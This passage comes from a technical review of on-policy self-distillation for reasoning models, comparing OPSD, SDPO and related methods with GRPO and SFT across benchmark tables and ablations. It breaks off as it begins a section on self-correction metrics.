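Zhao, Xie and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 100 steps on up to 30,000 problems from OpenThoughts, a public collection of worked solutions. The AIME 2025 peak of 43.9% mentioned earlier came at step 50 with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. By step 100 that score had slipped to 41.1%, but over the same 50 steps the model rose from 52.8% to 57.2% on AIME 2024 and from 27.8% to 29.2% on HMMT 2025, another student competition. Averaging the three tests at each checkpoint gives:

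| Model | Start | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 75 | Step 100 | GRPO, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 39.5% | 41.5% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 62.8% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 62.9% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 64.0% |

The smallest model's last checkpoint was its best, so its drop on AIME 2025 is not evidence of a general decline. The larger models ended about one point below their best, a difference too small to interpret. The GRPO column uses the best checkpoint for each test separately, which slightly overstates GRPO's performance. SFT on the same solutions lowered all three models' averages by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

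OPSD's large gain on the small model depends on some details of the loss. With reverse KL, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 35.0% at step 100, below the starting model. The loss also needs a limit on how much any one vocabulary entry can add to it. This clipping prevented accuracy on AIME 2024 from collapsing. Before clipping, Qwen3-1.7B differed from its teacher mostly in style, with a mean divergence of 0.85 on words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", compared with 0.14 on mathematical tokens.

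*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that policies can improve without the correct solution, so improvement alone does not show how much a policy learns from the solution itself (see "How much of the gain comes from the solution").

### What happens in longer runs

Zhao, Xie and colleagues warn that training beyond 100 steps can end in collapse. Two other groups ran OPSD and plotted its later course.

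Yang and colleagues trained the text-and-image model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The teacher's prompt included reasoning from a much larger model. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined up to step 100. Over the same period, the trained model increasingly referred to a solution that was not in its prompt. In one response, it did its own calculation and then wrote that "the reference solution says" otherwise. In the main results, OPSD averaged 52.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the starting model and 53.9% for GRPO. *CEPO* (2026) reports that both OPSD and SDPO scored below the starting model on four of five benchmarks.

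Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, ran OPSD for 500 steps with three seeds, on the same Qwen3 models and data source as the original paper. Their curve for AIME 2025 shows OPSD peaking early and then declining. The decline was from a high peak, though, because at step 500 OPSD was still well above the starting model at every size:

| Average over three mathematics tests, step 500 | Start | GRPO | OPSD | PBSD |
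|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.5% | 43.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.9% | 62.6% | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.5% | 63.8% | 64.2% | 65.2% |

These are the best results for OPSD in a long training run, and they show that it does not always collapse soon after step 100. The teacher in these runs was frozen, while Yang and colleagues updated theirs every 10 steps and used a learning rate ten times that of their GRPO run. Either difference could have sped up the decline in their run.

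PBSD, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, treats the teacher as a starting point for the target. If the reward for a response $y$ is $r(x,y)$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_T(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.2 to a response with a reward of 1 and 0.8 to a response with a reward of 0, the first response gets a target probability of about 0.40 when $\beta=1$. In practice, PBSD never calculates this reward. The teacher generates a full response given the solution, the policy generates one without it, and the loss raises the probability of the teacher's response relative to the policy's. PBSD copies the teacher more directly than OPSD does because it trains on the teacher's whole responses, yet its accuracy kept rising throughout the 500 steps.

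### Matching information the policy doesn't have

Yang and colleagues blame the difference in information between the teacher and the policy. A problem may have several good solutions, and the teacher's probabilities depend on which one is in its prompt. The policy has to choose without it. At one position, let $P_r$ be the teacher's distribution given solution $r$, let $\bar P$ be the average of these over the possible solutions, and let $Q$ be the policy's distribution. Splitting $\log(P_r/Q)$ into $\log(P_r/\bar P)+\log(\bar P/Q)$ and averaging over solutions gives

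$$\mathbb{E}_r\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_r\,\|\,Q)=D_{\text{KL}}(\bar P\,\|\,Q)+\mathbb{E}_r\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_r\,\|\,\bar P).$$

Training can bring the first term on the right to zero by making the policy match the average teacher. The second term is the mutual information between the solution and the next token, and changing the policy does not affect it.

For example, suppose half the solutions to a type of problem factor an equation and half complete the square. The teacher assigns probability 0.9 to the method in its prompt and 0.1 to the other. The policy can do no better than assign 0.5 to each, which gives a loss of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Even at this optimum, each training example pushes the logits by 0.4 towards one method or the other.

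These pushes average to zero over many examples, but Yang and colleagues argue that they still do damage because each update changes the policy before the next one. Early on, the useful pull towards the average teacher dominates. Once the policy is close to that average, only the pushes towards individual solutions remain, and the policy can reduce its loss further only by memorising which solution goes with which problem. Yang and colleagues propose that this explains both the early peak and the references to an absent solution.

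Their measurements fit the first part of the argument. Under OPSD, the KL divergence between the teacher and the policy dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its initial level. It fell steadily with an external teacher that had not seen the solution. They also trained two reduced versions of OPSD. Using only the teacher's most likely token as the target caused the most references to an absent solution, and using only the policy's most likely token caused the fewest. Accuracy fell faster in the versions with more such references.

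The identity is correct, but it doesn't prove that accuracy must fall. SFT also trains on one solution out of many, so its loss has a similar floor, and random updates that cancel on average are a normal part of training. The policy's references to a solution also have a simpler explanation, since a teacher with a solution in its prompt is likely to mention it and the policy may just be learning to do the same.

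In their remedy, RLSD, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusts by how much. Each token's advantage is multiplied by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's in a correct rollout, and by the inverse in a wrong one. Clipping and averaging with the plain advantage keep the result within 10% of GRPO's, and the adjustment shrinks to zero over the first 50 steps. RLSD averaged 56.2%, 2.3 points above GRPO, which is a surprisingly large gain for such a small change. It also avoided the late decline, but it was ordinary GRPO from step 50 onwards, so we can't infer much from this about whether the teacher's signal is safe in a long run.

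### A teacher that writes with too much confidence

Robert and Qader connect this problem to robotics, where a policy that imitates a teacher with hidden information can learn provably poor behaviour. They conclude that the harm comes from the kind of information in the teacher's prompt, not from self-distillation itself. This points to a weakness in the argument about a floor, which treats the average teacher as a good target. If every informed teacher skips the checks that an uninformed solver needs, the average teacher will skip them too.

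Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing a solution changes a model's writing. They took 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts, had the model answer them with different prompts, and counted how often it used ten words of doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

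| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its thinking section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response that the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model was given the full solution, its responses were much shorter and expressed doubt only a third as often per token. This is reasonable for a model that has the answer, but the trained policy has to work without it. To test the effect of imitating this style, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on responses written without help, and to 20.2% after training on responses written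 with the solution in view.

They then ran SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems, using a frozen teacher with the full solution in its prompt. The same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the teacher's solution left out the thinking section. Accuracy fell sharply at the start of training, with no early gain, then partly recovered but stayed below GRPO's. For Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and no thinking section in the solution, SDPO matched GRPO on the training problems, but accuracy on AIME 2024 steadily declined.

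Two further tests by Kim and colleagues help identify the cause. In the first, they trained the model with GRPO but gave each of the ten words an advantage of at most −0.5, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO, so suppressing doubt does some harm even without a teacher. In the second, they cut SDPO's learning rate to a tenth. If random updates towards individual solutions were the main problem, smaller steps should have helped average them out. The model declined more slowly but ended up behaving the same way, which fits a bad target better than a noisy one.

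Less doubt doesn't always reduce accuracy. On chemistry questions, SDPO produced shorter and more accurate responses than GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the data, which contain only six problem types, the same in training and testing. (The section "How much of the gain comes from the solution" covers SDPO's results on unseen problems.)

### A penalty on reconsidering

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) examines how the informed teacher affects individual words in the policy's rollouts. It compares thinking models, which write a long deliberation before they answer, with instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly. After OPSD on 15,000 OpenThoughts problems, all five thinking models had lower average scores across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with losses ranging from 0.8 points for OLMo-7B-Think to 6.4 for Qwen3-1.7B.

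Comparing thinking models directly with instruction-tuned models gives less clear results. On Countdown, a number puzzle, two instruction-tuned models each gained 0.6 points. Of the matching thinking models, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. An experiment with Qwen3-4B gives better evidence because this one model can write rollouts with thinking on or off. Tested with thinking on, the model scored 59.1% before training, 53.2% after OPSD on thinking rollouts, and 59.0% after OPSD on rollouts without thinking.

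This helps reconcile the studies. Zhao, Xie and colleagues also turned thinking off for the policy's training rollouts, and their Qwen3-4B model likewise performed almost the same after training as before. Someone who follows their recipe but leaves thinking on may get a much worse result.

Kaur and colleagues also separated the effect of the solution from that of the teacher, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy:

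| Teacher | Solution in its prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 30.8% |

Adding the solution to the larger teacher's prompt made the teacher harmful instead of helpful, although nothing else about it changed. This comparison also rules out the 4,096-token limit on training rollouts as the sole cause of the harm, because every trained model in the table had that limit. Adding only the final answer to the prompt was less harmful than adding a full solution.

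Their explanation concerns forks, positions where the rollout could go several ways, which they define as those where the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25. With the full solution in the prompt, the median share of forks in the thinking model's rollouts fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%, while for the instruction-tuned model it stayed near 6%. At forks, a teacher without the solution tended to favour words that begin a reconsideration, while a teacher with it penalised them. For instance, if the policy gives "wait" a probability of 0.10, the word's advantage is ln 2 ≈ +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.20, and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 when the teacher gives it 0.04. The trained models used fewer words that express checking, backtracking and doubt, even relative to the length of their responses.

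The losses appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, OPSD models matched or beat their starting models, because their shorter responses more often finished within the limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they matched or did worse than their starting models. An evaluation with a low limit could therefore show a gain for a model that has lost some of its ability to correct itself.

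These measurements don't show whether the penalty falls on useful reconsiderations or wasted ones. Writing "Wait" after a mistake may save the rollout, but after a correct step it only wastes time. The teacher can't use a solution to distinguish these cases, so some methods add a critique of the error (see "Giving the teacher a diagnosis instead of a solution").

### Copying a degraded policy into the teacher

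Updating the teacher during training, which is meant to improve it along with the policy, can cause another problem. Kim and colleagues found that SDPO's usual update, which moves the teacher 5% of the way towards the policy at each step, did worse than keeping the teacher frozen. The policy learned to write more confidently, which made the next teacher more confident still.

Guo and colleagues varied how often the teacher was updated, using Qwen3-8B and SDPO's form of teacher on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Copying the policy into the teacher every step made responses grow past 8,000 tokens by step 10, and they had to stop the run. Copying it every 50 steps gave the best accuracy after 100 steps, 75.5%, compared with 69.7% for a frozen teacher. When they continued this schedule to 300 steps, accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189 and did not recover.

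They trace this to the refresh at step 150, when the policy's entropy was about 0.98, well above its average of 0.54. The refresh copied this unstable policy into the teacher, and by step 189 the policy was producing repetitive text with almost no entropy. The link is less than certain, since accuracy peaked 37 steps after the refresh. But a control supports it, because the model didn't collapse when they kept the teacher from step 100 frozen for the rest of the run.

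An old teacher protects the policy because it still gives sensible probabilities after strange text. If the policy starts to repeat a token with probability 0.99 and the old teacher gives that token 0.05, the loss strongly penalizes the repetition. After a refresh, the teacher has the same weights as the policy and may also give the token about 0.99, which would remove the penalty. Once accuracy reaches zero, later refreshes don't help, because they copy the damaged policy again and there is no successful rollout to put in the teacher's prompt.

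Guo and colleagues instead propose refreshing the teacher only when three conditions hold. A minimum number of steps must have passed, the recent average reward must exceed its level at the last refresh by a set margin, and the longest recent responses must not be too long relative to the average. In the chemistry run, these conditions allowed refreshes at steps 45, 85 and 130. The policy never reached the reward needed for a fourth refresh, so the teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%.

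| Teacher, chemistry, 300 steps | Refreshes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 6 | 0% |
| Moved 4% towards the policy at each step | Continuous | 71.3% |
| Frozen at the start | 0 | 72.5% |
| Frozen from step 100 | 2 | 76.5% |
| Refreshed under all three conditions | 3 | 80.6% |
| Refreshed without the reward condition | 6 | 0% |

Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218, so the condition was necessary here. Across seeds, refreshing every 50 steps led to collapse in all three chemistry runs and all three biology runs, while the gated schedule never did.

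The gate prevented total collapse but not a slower decline. Accuracy with the gated teacher fell from a best of 57.3% to 48.5% on biology, and from 64.3% to 53.6% on a tool-use task. Freezing the teacher is a simpler precaution, and Yu and colleagues found no clear benefit from refreshing theirs every five steps. But freezing doesn't protect against an overconfident target. Kim and colleagues measured the large losses in mathematics in SDPO runs that already had a frozen teacher.

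## How much of the gain comes from the solution

OPSD's early gains don't show that the policy learned anything from the solutions, because the informed teacher usually differs from the policy in a second way. In the original recipe, the teacher scores with thinking on, while the policy writes its training rollouts with thinking off. The policy could improve just by picking up the teacher's habit of deliberating, or by memorising the training problems. Separating these possibilities takes control runs that change one thing at a time:

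| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the solution from the teacher's prompt | Whether the teacher needs a solution at all |
| Replace it with another problem's solution | Whether it has to be the right solution |
| Give the teacher and the policy the same thinking mode | Whether the gain comes from the difference in mode |
| Test on unseen problems and other subjects | Whether the policy memorised its training problems |
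| Train well past the first peak | Whether the gain lasts |

A teacher that is given the problem but not the solution is useful as a control only if it differs from the policy in some other way, such as its thinking mode. If the two start with the same weights, prompt and thinking mode, they assign identical probabilities, so the loss is zero and the policy never changes.

Using another problem's solution keeps a worked example in the prompt. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* tells the teacher that the example comes from a different problem and isn't a hint. Adhinarta and colleagues present the example as if it were the right solution.

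### What the solution does for the teacher

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Haoyi Qiu and Akshat Agarwal used three Qwen3 models to trace the solution's effect from the teacher's prompt to the policy's answers. They first checked whether the teacher can use a solution. For each model, they collected mathematics problems it had failed in all 12 attempts, then had the teacher try each one four more times. They also cut 50 faulty rollouts per model just after a verified error and had the teacher continue from there.

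| Teacher's task | Model | Problem only | Another problem's solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard problem | 1.7B | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| | 4B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| | 8B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| Recover after an error | 1.7B | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| | 4B | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| | 8B | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |
| Flag a faulty opening | 1.7B | 23.0% | – | 25.5% |
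| | 4B | 14.5% | – | 13.0% |
| | 8B | 18.5% | – | 16.5% |

Giving the model the problem's own solution raised recovery by 22.5 to 26 points, while giving it another problem's solution lowered recovery. The benefit therefore comes from the solution's content and not just from a longer prompt. However, some of the success on hard problems was copying. An audit found that a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the supplied solution.

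A teacher can recover without noticing the error by solving the problem again from the solution, so Qiu and Agarwal asked it directly whether an opening was correct so far. They used 200 pairs per model, each with a sound and a faulty opening from the same rollout. With the solution in view, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty openings. It judged both openings correctly in 6.5% to 13% of pairs, which was not reliably better than without the solution. Between 3% and 21% of its replies had no readable verdict and were counted as wrong, but these were too few to explain the result.

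However, OPSD trains on the teacher's token probabilities, which might contain information missing from the teacher's verdicts. The solution changed these probabilities in every setting, most of all for words of doubt. If the solution helped the teacher identify bad reasoning, the teacher and the policy should diverge more on wrong rollouts than on correct ones. After 100 steps, a randomly chosen wrong rollout had a larger divergence than a randomly chosen correct one 45% to 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. A teacher given only the problem separated wrong rollouts from correct ones about equally well.

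That measure averages over 512 tokens, so it could miss a useful signal from the teacher at a few positions. Qiu and Agarwal also ran a more local test, in which the policy wrote four short continuations from a point just before a verified error. They compared the continuation with the highest probability under the policy to the one with the highest probability under the informed teacher relative to the policy. At 1.7B, using the teacher to choose raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1%. At 4B and 8B the changes were +0.7 and −1.2 points, and the gain at 1.7B did not reappear on a second set of problems.

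### Training with a teacher that sees only the problem

Each model in the main comparison trained for 100 steps on 3,200 problems, with three seeds. The teacher scored with thinking on, and the policy wrote its rollouts with thinking off. Only the teacher's access to the solution differed between the conditions. Accuracy is the average over five sets of competition problems.

| Model | Thinking in tests | Start | Teacher with solution | Problem-only teacher | Difference |
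|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Off | 8.67% | 8.51% | 9.87% | +1.36 |
| 4B | Off | 16.08% | 28.66% | 43.87% | +15.21 |
| 8B | Off | 18.35% | 36.07% | 44.67% | +8.60 |
| 1.7B | On | 36.26% | 41.60% | 39.01% | −2.59 |
| 4B | On | 60.42% | 60.25% | 60.96% | +0.71 |
| 8B | On | 62.52% | 64.58% | 64.49% | −0.09 |

In tests with thinking off, the problem-only teacher did better than the informed teacher at all three sizes, although the interval for the 1.7B difference (−0.33 to +2.93) includes zero. At step 20, the informed teacher was ahead instead, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. But every model was below its starting accuracy at that step, so the solution had only reduced an early drop in accuracy.

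The strongest evidence that the solution helps comes from Qwen3-1.7B tested with thinking on. It gained 5.3 points with the solution and 2.7 without it, and the solution helped at every checkpoint. OPSD's largest gain in the original paper also came from this combination. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the comparison on different tests, using the best checkpoint of each run. The model gained 7.4 points with the right solution, 6.6 with another problem's solution and 5.3 with none. Having a worked example in the prompt, even one for another problem, therefore accounted for 1.3 of the 2.1 points that the right solution added. The other 0.8 points could easily be noise. According to Qiu and Agarwal's review of related work, *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that another problem's solution can do better than the right one on several benchmarks.

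Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether training lets a policy solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They selected problems that each model had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off, and trained on them for about 16 passes. Accuracy with thinking off reached only 3.2% to 7.2%, whether or not the teacher was given a solution. With thinking on, the same trained models succeeded in 61.7% to 78.2% of attempts. There were only 60, 24 and 11 such problems at the three model sizes, so training lasted 6 to 30 updates, and a longer run might have done better.

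### The role of the teacher's thinking mode

To separate the effect of thinking mode, Qiu and Agarwal kept the solution in the teacher's prompt and varied the mode of both teacher and policy. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy after 100 steps was:

| Teacher's thinking | Thinking in training rollouts | Tested with thinking off | Tested with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 16.1% | 60.4% |
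| Off | Off | 15.2% | 60.4% |
| On | On | 15.5% | 58.0% |
| On | Off | 28.7% | 60.3% |
| Off | On | 10.0% | 27.6% |

The only large gain came from pairing a thinking teacher with a policy that wrote without thinking. Reversing the modes sharply reduced accuracy. At 1.7B, accuracy with thinking on fell from 36.3% to 1.3%. Including a solution in the prompt didn't prevent the drop.

The likely explanation is that the policy can already deliberate and learns to do so even with thinking switched off. Adhinarta and colleagues found direct signs of this in Qwen3 models trained with a thinking teacher. When thinking was off and the thinking section was already closed, these models often wrote an extra marker to close it. Their responses also became about three to six times as long. GRPO-trained and untrained Qwen3 models never wrote the extra marker.

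The next table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, tested with thinking off. The figure in brackets is the share of responses with a stray marker. All the self-distillation runs used a thinking teacher, and SFT used the OpenThoughts data.

| Model | Start | Right solution | No solution | Another problem's solution | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.1% | 19.5% (31.7%) | 12.3% (3.2%) | 22.1% (42.2%) | 27.9% (48.4%) |
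| Qwen3-4B | 18.0% | 45.8% (64.1%) | 34.4% (20.3%) | 46.1% (69.9%) | 48.5% (53.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3% | 33.1% (30.6%) | 44.6% (40.1%) | 33.2% (25.2%) | 50.0% (75.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8% | 50.8% (55.7%) | 55.7% (67.7%) | 52.1% (64.6%) | 51.4% (48.4%) |

Among the self-distilled versions of each model, accuracy rises with the share of stray markers, apart from a near tie at 8B. The right solution never gave the highest accuracy. On average, turning on the teacher's thinking raised accuracy by 7.6, 22.9, 17.3 and 28.9 points, in order from the smallest model to the largest, while replacing the right solution with one from another problem changed it by at most 2.2 points.

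OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has no thinking switch, so Adhinarta and colleagues used a separate thinking model from the same family to teach it. The gain was 13.8 points, compared with 3.6 when OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was its own teacher.

For Qwen3-4B, removing the solution added 15.2 points in Qiu and Agarwal's experiment but subtracted 11.4 in Adhinarta and colleagues'. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Qiu and Agarwal gave their problem-only teacher the same plain prompt as the policy. Adhinarta and colleagues kept the informed teacher's prompt, including its request to explore and backtrack, and left the space for the solution empty. If the wording matters this much, a fair control has to use the same wording with and without the solution.

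### Where the solution does add something

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested whether a model learns more from a fuller solution. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six versions of the reference solution, all with the same final answer, ranging from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace averaging 4,916 tokens. Thinking was turned on for the teacher and during testing, but off for the policy's training rollouts.

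After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no reference and 1.7 with another problem's answer. It gained 2.4 points with either the right answer alone or the full trace, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference is no longer significant after correcting for the six versions tested.

The full trace helped SmolLM3-3B more clearly, adding 2.0 points over training without a reference at step 50. By step 100 the model was below its starting accuracy with or without a reference, though the drop was smaller with the full trace. When Zhang and colleagues had the policy write its training rollouts with thinking on, accuracy fell in both model families with the same references. Thinking mode wasn't the only change in that test, because the rollouts were also much longer and the training loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens.

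Better evidence comes from Purified OPSD, a variant that Qiu and Agarwal tested over a longer run. It tries to remove the part of the teacher's preference that comes from simply continuing the solution. The frozen starting model calculates next-token probabilities three times, with the problem alone ($p_0$), with the solution alone ($p_{\text{sol}}$) and with both ($p_T$). Apart from a soft limit on the last term, the target is

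$$\log p_{\text{target}}(v)=\text{constant}+\log p_0(v)+\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_{\text{sol}}(v)}.$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 both with the solution alone and with the problem added, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The token gets no extra reinforcement because the teacher is just as likely to produce it without the problem.

With thinking on for both teacher and policy, ordinary OPSD ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the starting Qwen3 models after 100 steps, while Purified OPSD ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above them. A teacher given only the problem would have produced no update in this setting, so the gain depended on a solution in the teacher's prompt. A purified run using another problem's solution would test whether the solution has to match the problem.

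The two methods also use different losses, so Qiu and Agarwal repeated the comparison on OLMo-3-7B-Think with the same loss for both. The model's score fell from 55.8% to 52.4% with the ordinary target and rose to 58.5% with the purified one, which was better in all three seeds. When they extended one Qwen3-4B run of each method to 200 steps, the purified target still scored higher, at 61.9% against 56.8%. Showing the teacher a solution therefore does not necessarily cause the late decline.

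### Unseen problems and other domains

SDPO's reported gains in programming could reflect memorisation. The original study trained the model on every problem in LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, with half of each problem's test cases withheld, then evaluated it on the same problems with all their test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two equal sets and trained on only one. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps with four seeds.

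| Model | GRPO, change on unseen problems | SDPO, change on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO was ahead early on the training problems. At step 80, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6% with SDPO and 43.8% with GRPO. GRPO overtook SDPO at around step 160 on both Qwen3 models and finished at 50.9% against 48.9% on the 8B model, though SDPO kept its lead on OLMo's training problems. Testing only on the training problems at step 80 would have made SDPO look better, even though it was already behind on unseen problems.

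SDPO's programs usually passed the withheld tests for the training problems as well, so the policy had learned working programs for those problems and hadn't just fitted the visible tests. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs per problem than GRPO, which is consistent with SDPO copying the policy's own successful attempts.

In the experiments on science questions and tool use, Qwen3-8B was trained on one domain at a time and tested on all five. Average accuracy on the training domain rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO was clearly better in chemistry (77.7% versus 68.9%), while GRPO was clearly better in tool use (66.3% versus 53.5%).

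SDPO and GRPO differed more in the domains outside the training data. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. When the training domain was tool use, SDPO raised accuracy in the others by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1. However, these runs don't isolate the effect of the objective, because SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. Adhinarta and colleagues lowered GRPO's rate because its training was unstable at the higher rate. Larger steps could account for some of the accuracy lost with SDPO. In the programming runs, both methods used the same learning rate.

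### Does the update point towards higher reward?

One argument for self-distillation assumes that the informed teacher is close to an ideal teacher, which takes the current policy and moves probability towards correct responses:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $R(y)$ is the verifiable reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the teacher favours correct responses, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that, on a single problem, reinforcement learning on the reward, SFT on the teacher's responses, and distillation towards the teacher all push the policy in the same direction and differ only in step size.

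The proof for SFT is short. As in Wu and colleagues' derivation, the first step rewrites the SFT update as an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)].$$

The last step holds because the reward is 0 or 1, so $e^{R/\beta}=1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)R$, and because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. This leaves the reinforcement learning update multiplied by a positive number.

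If the informed teacher were close to this ideal, its updates should point in a similar direction to those of reinforcement learning. Adhinarta and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each method's gradient on the training problems and GRPO's gradient on held-out problems. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. A small enough step along a method's gradient raises the held-out reward if the value is positive and lowers it if the value is negative.

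In mathematics, GRPO with thinking off had positive values on all four Qwen3 models, from 0.018 to 0.166, but only the two largest models had values clearly above zero. On Qwen3, all 24 versions of OPSD had negative values, from −0.205 to −0.067, and the choice of solution made little difference. On OLMo, OPSD's values were slightly positive but within the margin of error. In programming, SDPO's value on Qwen3-8B was −0.167, compared with +0.121 for GRPO.

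This is good evidence against the assumption that the teacher is ideal on Qwen3. It is much weaker evidence about how a full run turns out, because the test covers only a very small first step from the starting model. For example, OPSD with a thinking teacher had a value of about −0.16 on Qwen3-8B, yet it raised accuracy with thinking off from 19.3% to between 33% and 45%.

### Why SFT on a stronger model's solutions is a separate question

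SFT also had negative values in the gradient test on all four Qwen3 models, from −0.153 to −0.056. But it still beat every version of OPSD with thinking off at the three smaller sizes, and it raised Qwen3-8B from 19.3% to 50.0%. The negative values are therefore not a reason to reject SFT.

The teacher audit doesn't either, because the weakness it found is in a step that SFT doesn't have. In OPSD, the solution reaches the policy only through a copy of the same model, which has to turn it into useful preferences about the policy's own rollouts. SFT trains directly on the expert's text, so it doesn't depend on a weak model's ability to judge that text. SFT can also add new kinds of correct solution, as it did in Matsutani and colleagues' comparison.

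Much of SFT's gain may also come from deliberating when thinking is off, rather than from learning the expert's reasoning. The SFT models wrote the stray thinking marker in 48% to 75% of their responses. With thinking on in the tests, SFT added 3.2 points at 1.7B and left the larger models 0.1 to 0.8 points below their starting accuracy. To check this, a trainer could fine-tune the model on correct solutions that it wrote itself with thinking on. If this control gains as much as SFT on the expert's solutions, the expert's reasoning probably added little.

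## Training a model to revise its first answer

A model can also train on its own mistakes without an expert solution. In the simplest arrangement, it answers a problem, is asked to check its work, and answers again. During training, a program scores both answers. At test time, the model isn't told whether its first answer was right, so it has to judge whether to change it.

### Asking for a second attempt without training

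The first experiments simply asked models to revise their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing their answers sometimes made them less accurate. This finding prompted much of the work below, but it no longer describes what models can do.

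Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran similar tests on newer models and got results that depended on the task. On SAT problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the SAT problems, probably because a proposed solution is easy to check even when it is hard to find. Revision helped less on multiple-choice questions. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On expert-level questions, the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 10.6% and 9.3%. About two thirds of Gemini's first answers to those questions were wrong, so a lack of errors to fix can't explain its small gain.

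### Measuring the change between attempts

Accuracy on the second attempt doesn't show how the model got there. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also report two rates, both as shares of all problems. The wrong-to-right rate counts problems that the model fails at first and then solves, and the right-to-wrong rate counts those it solves and then spoils. The measures are linked:

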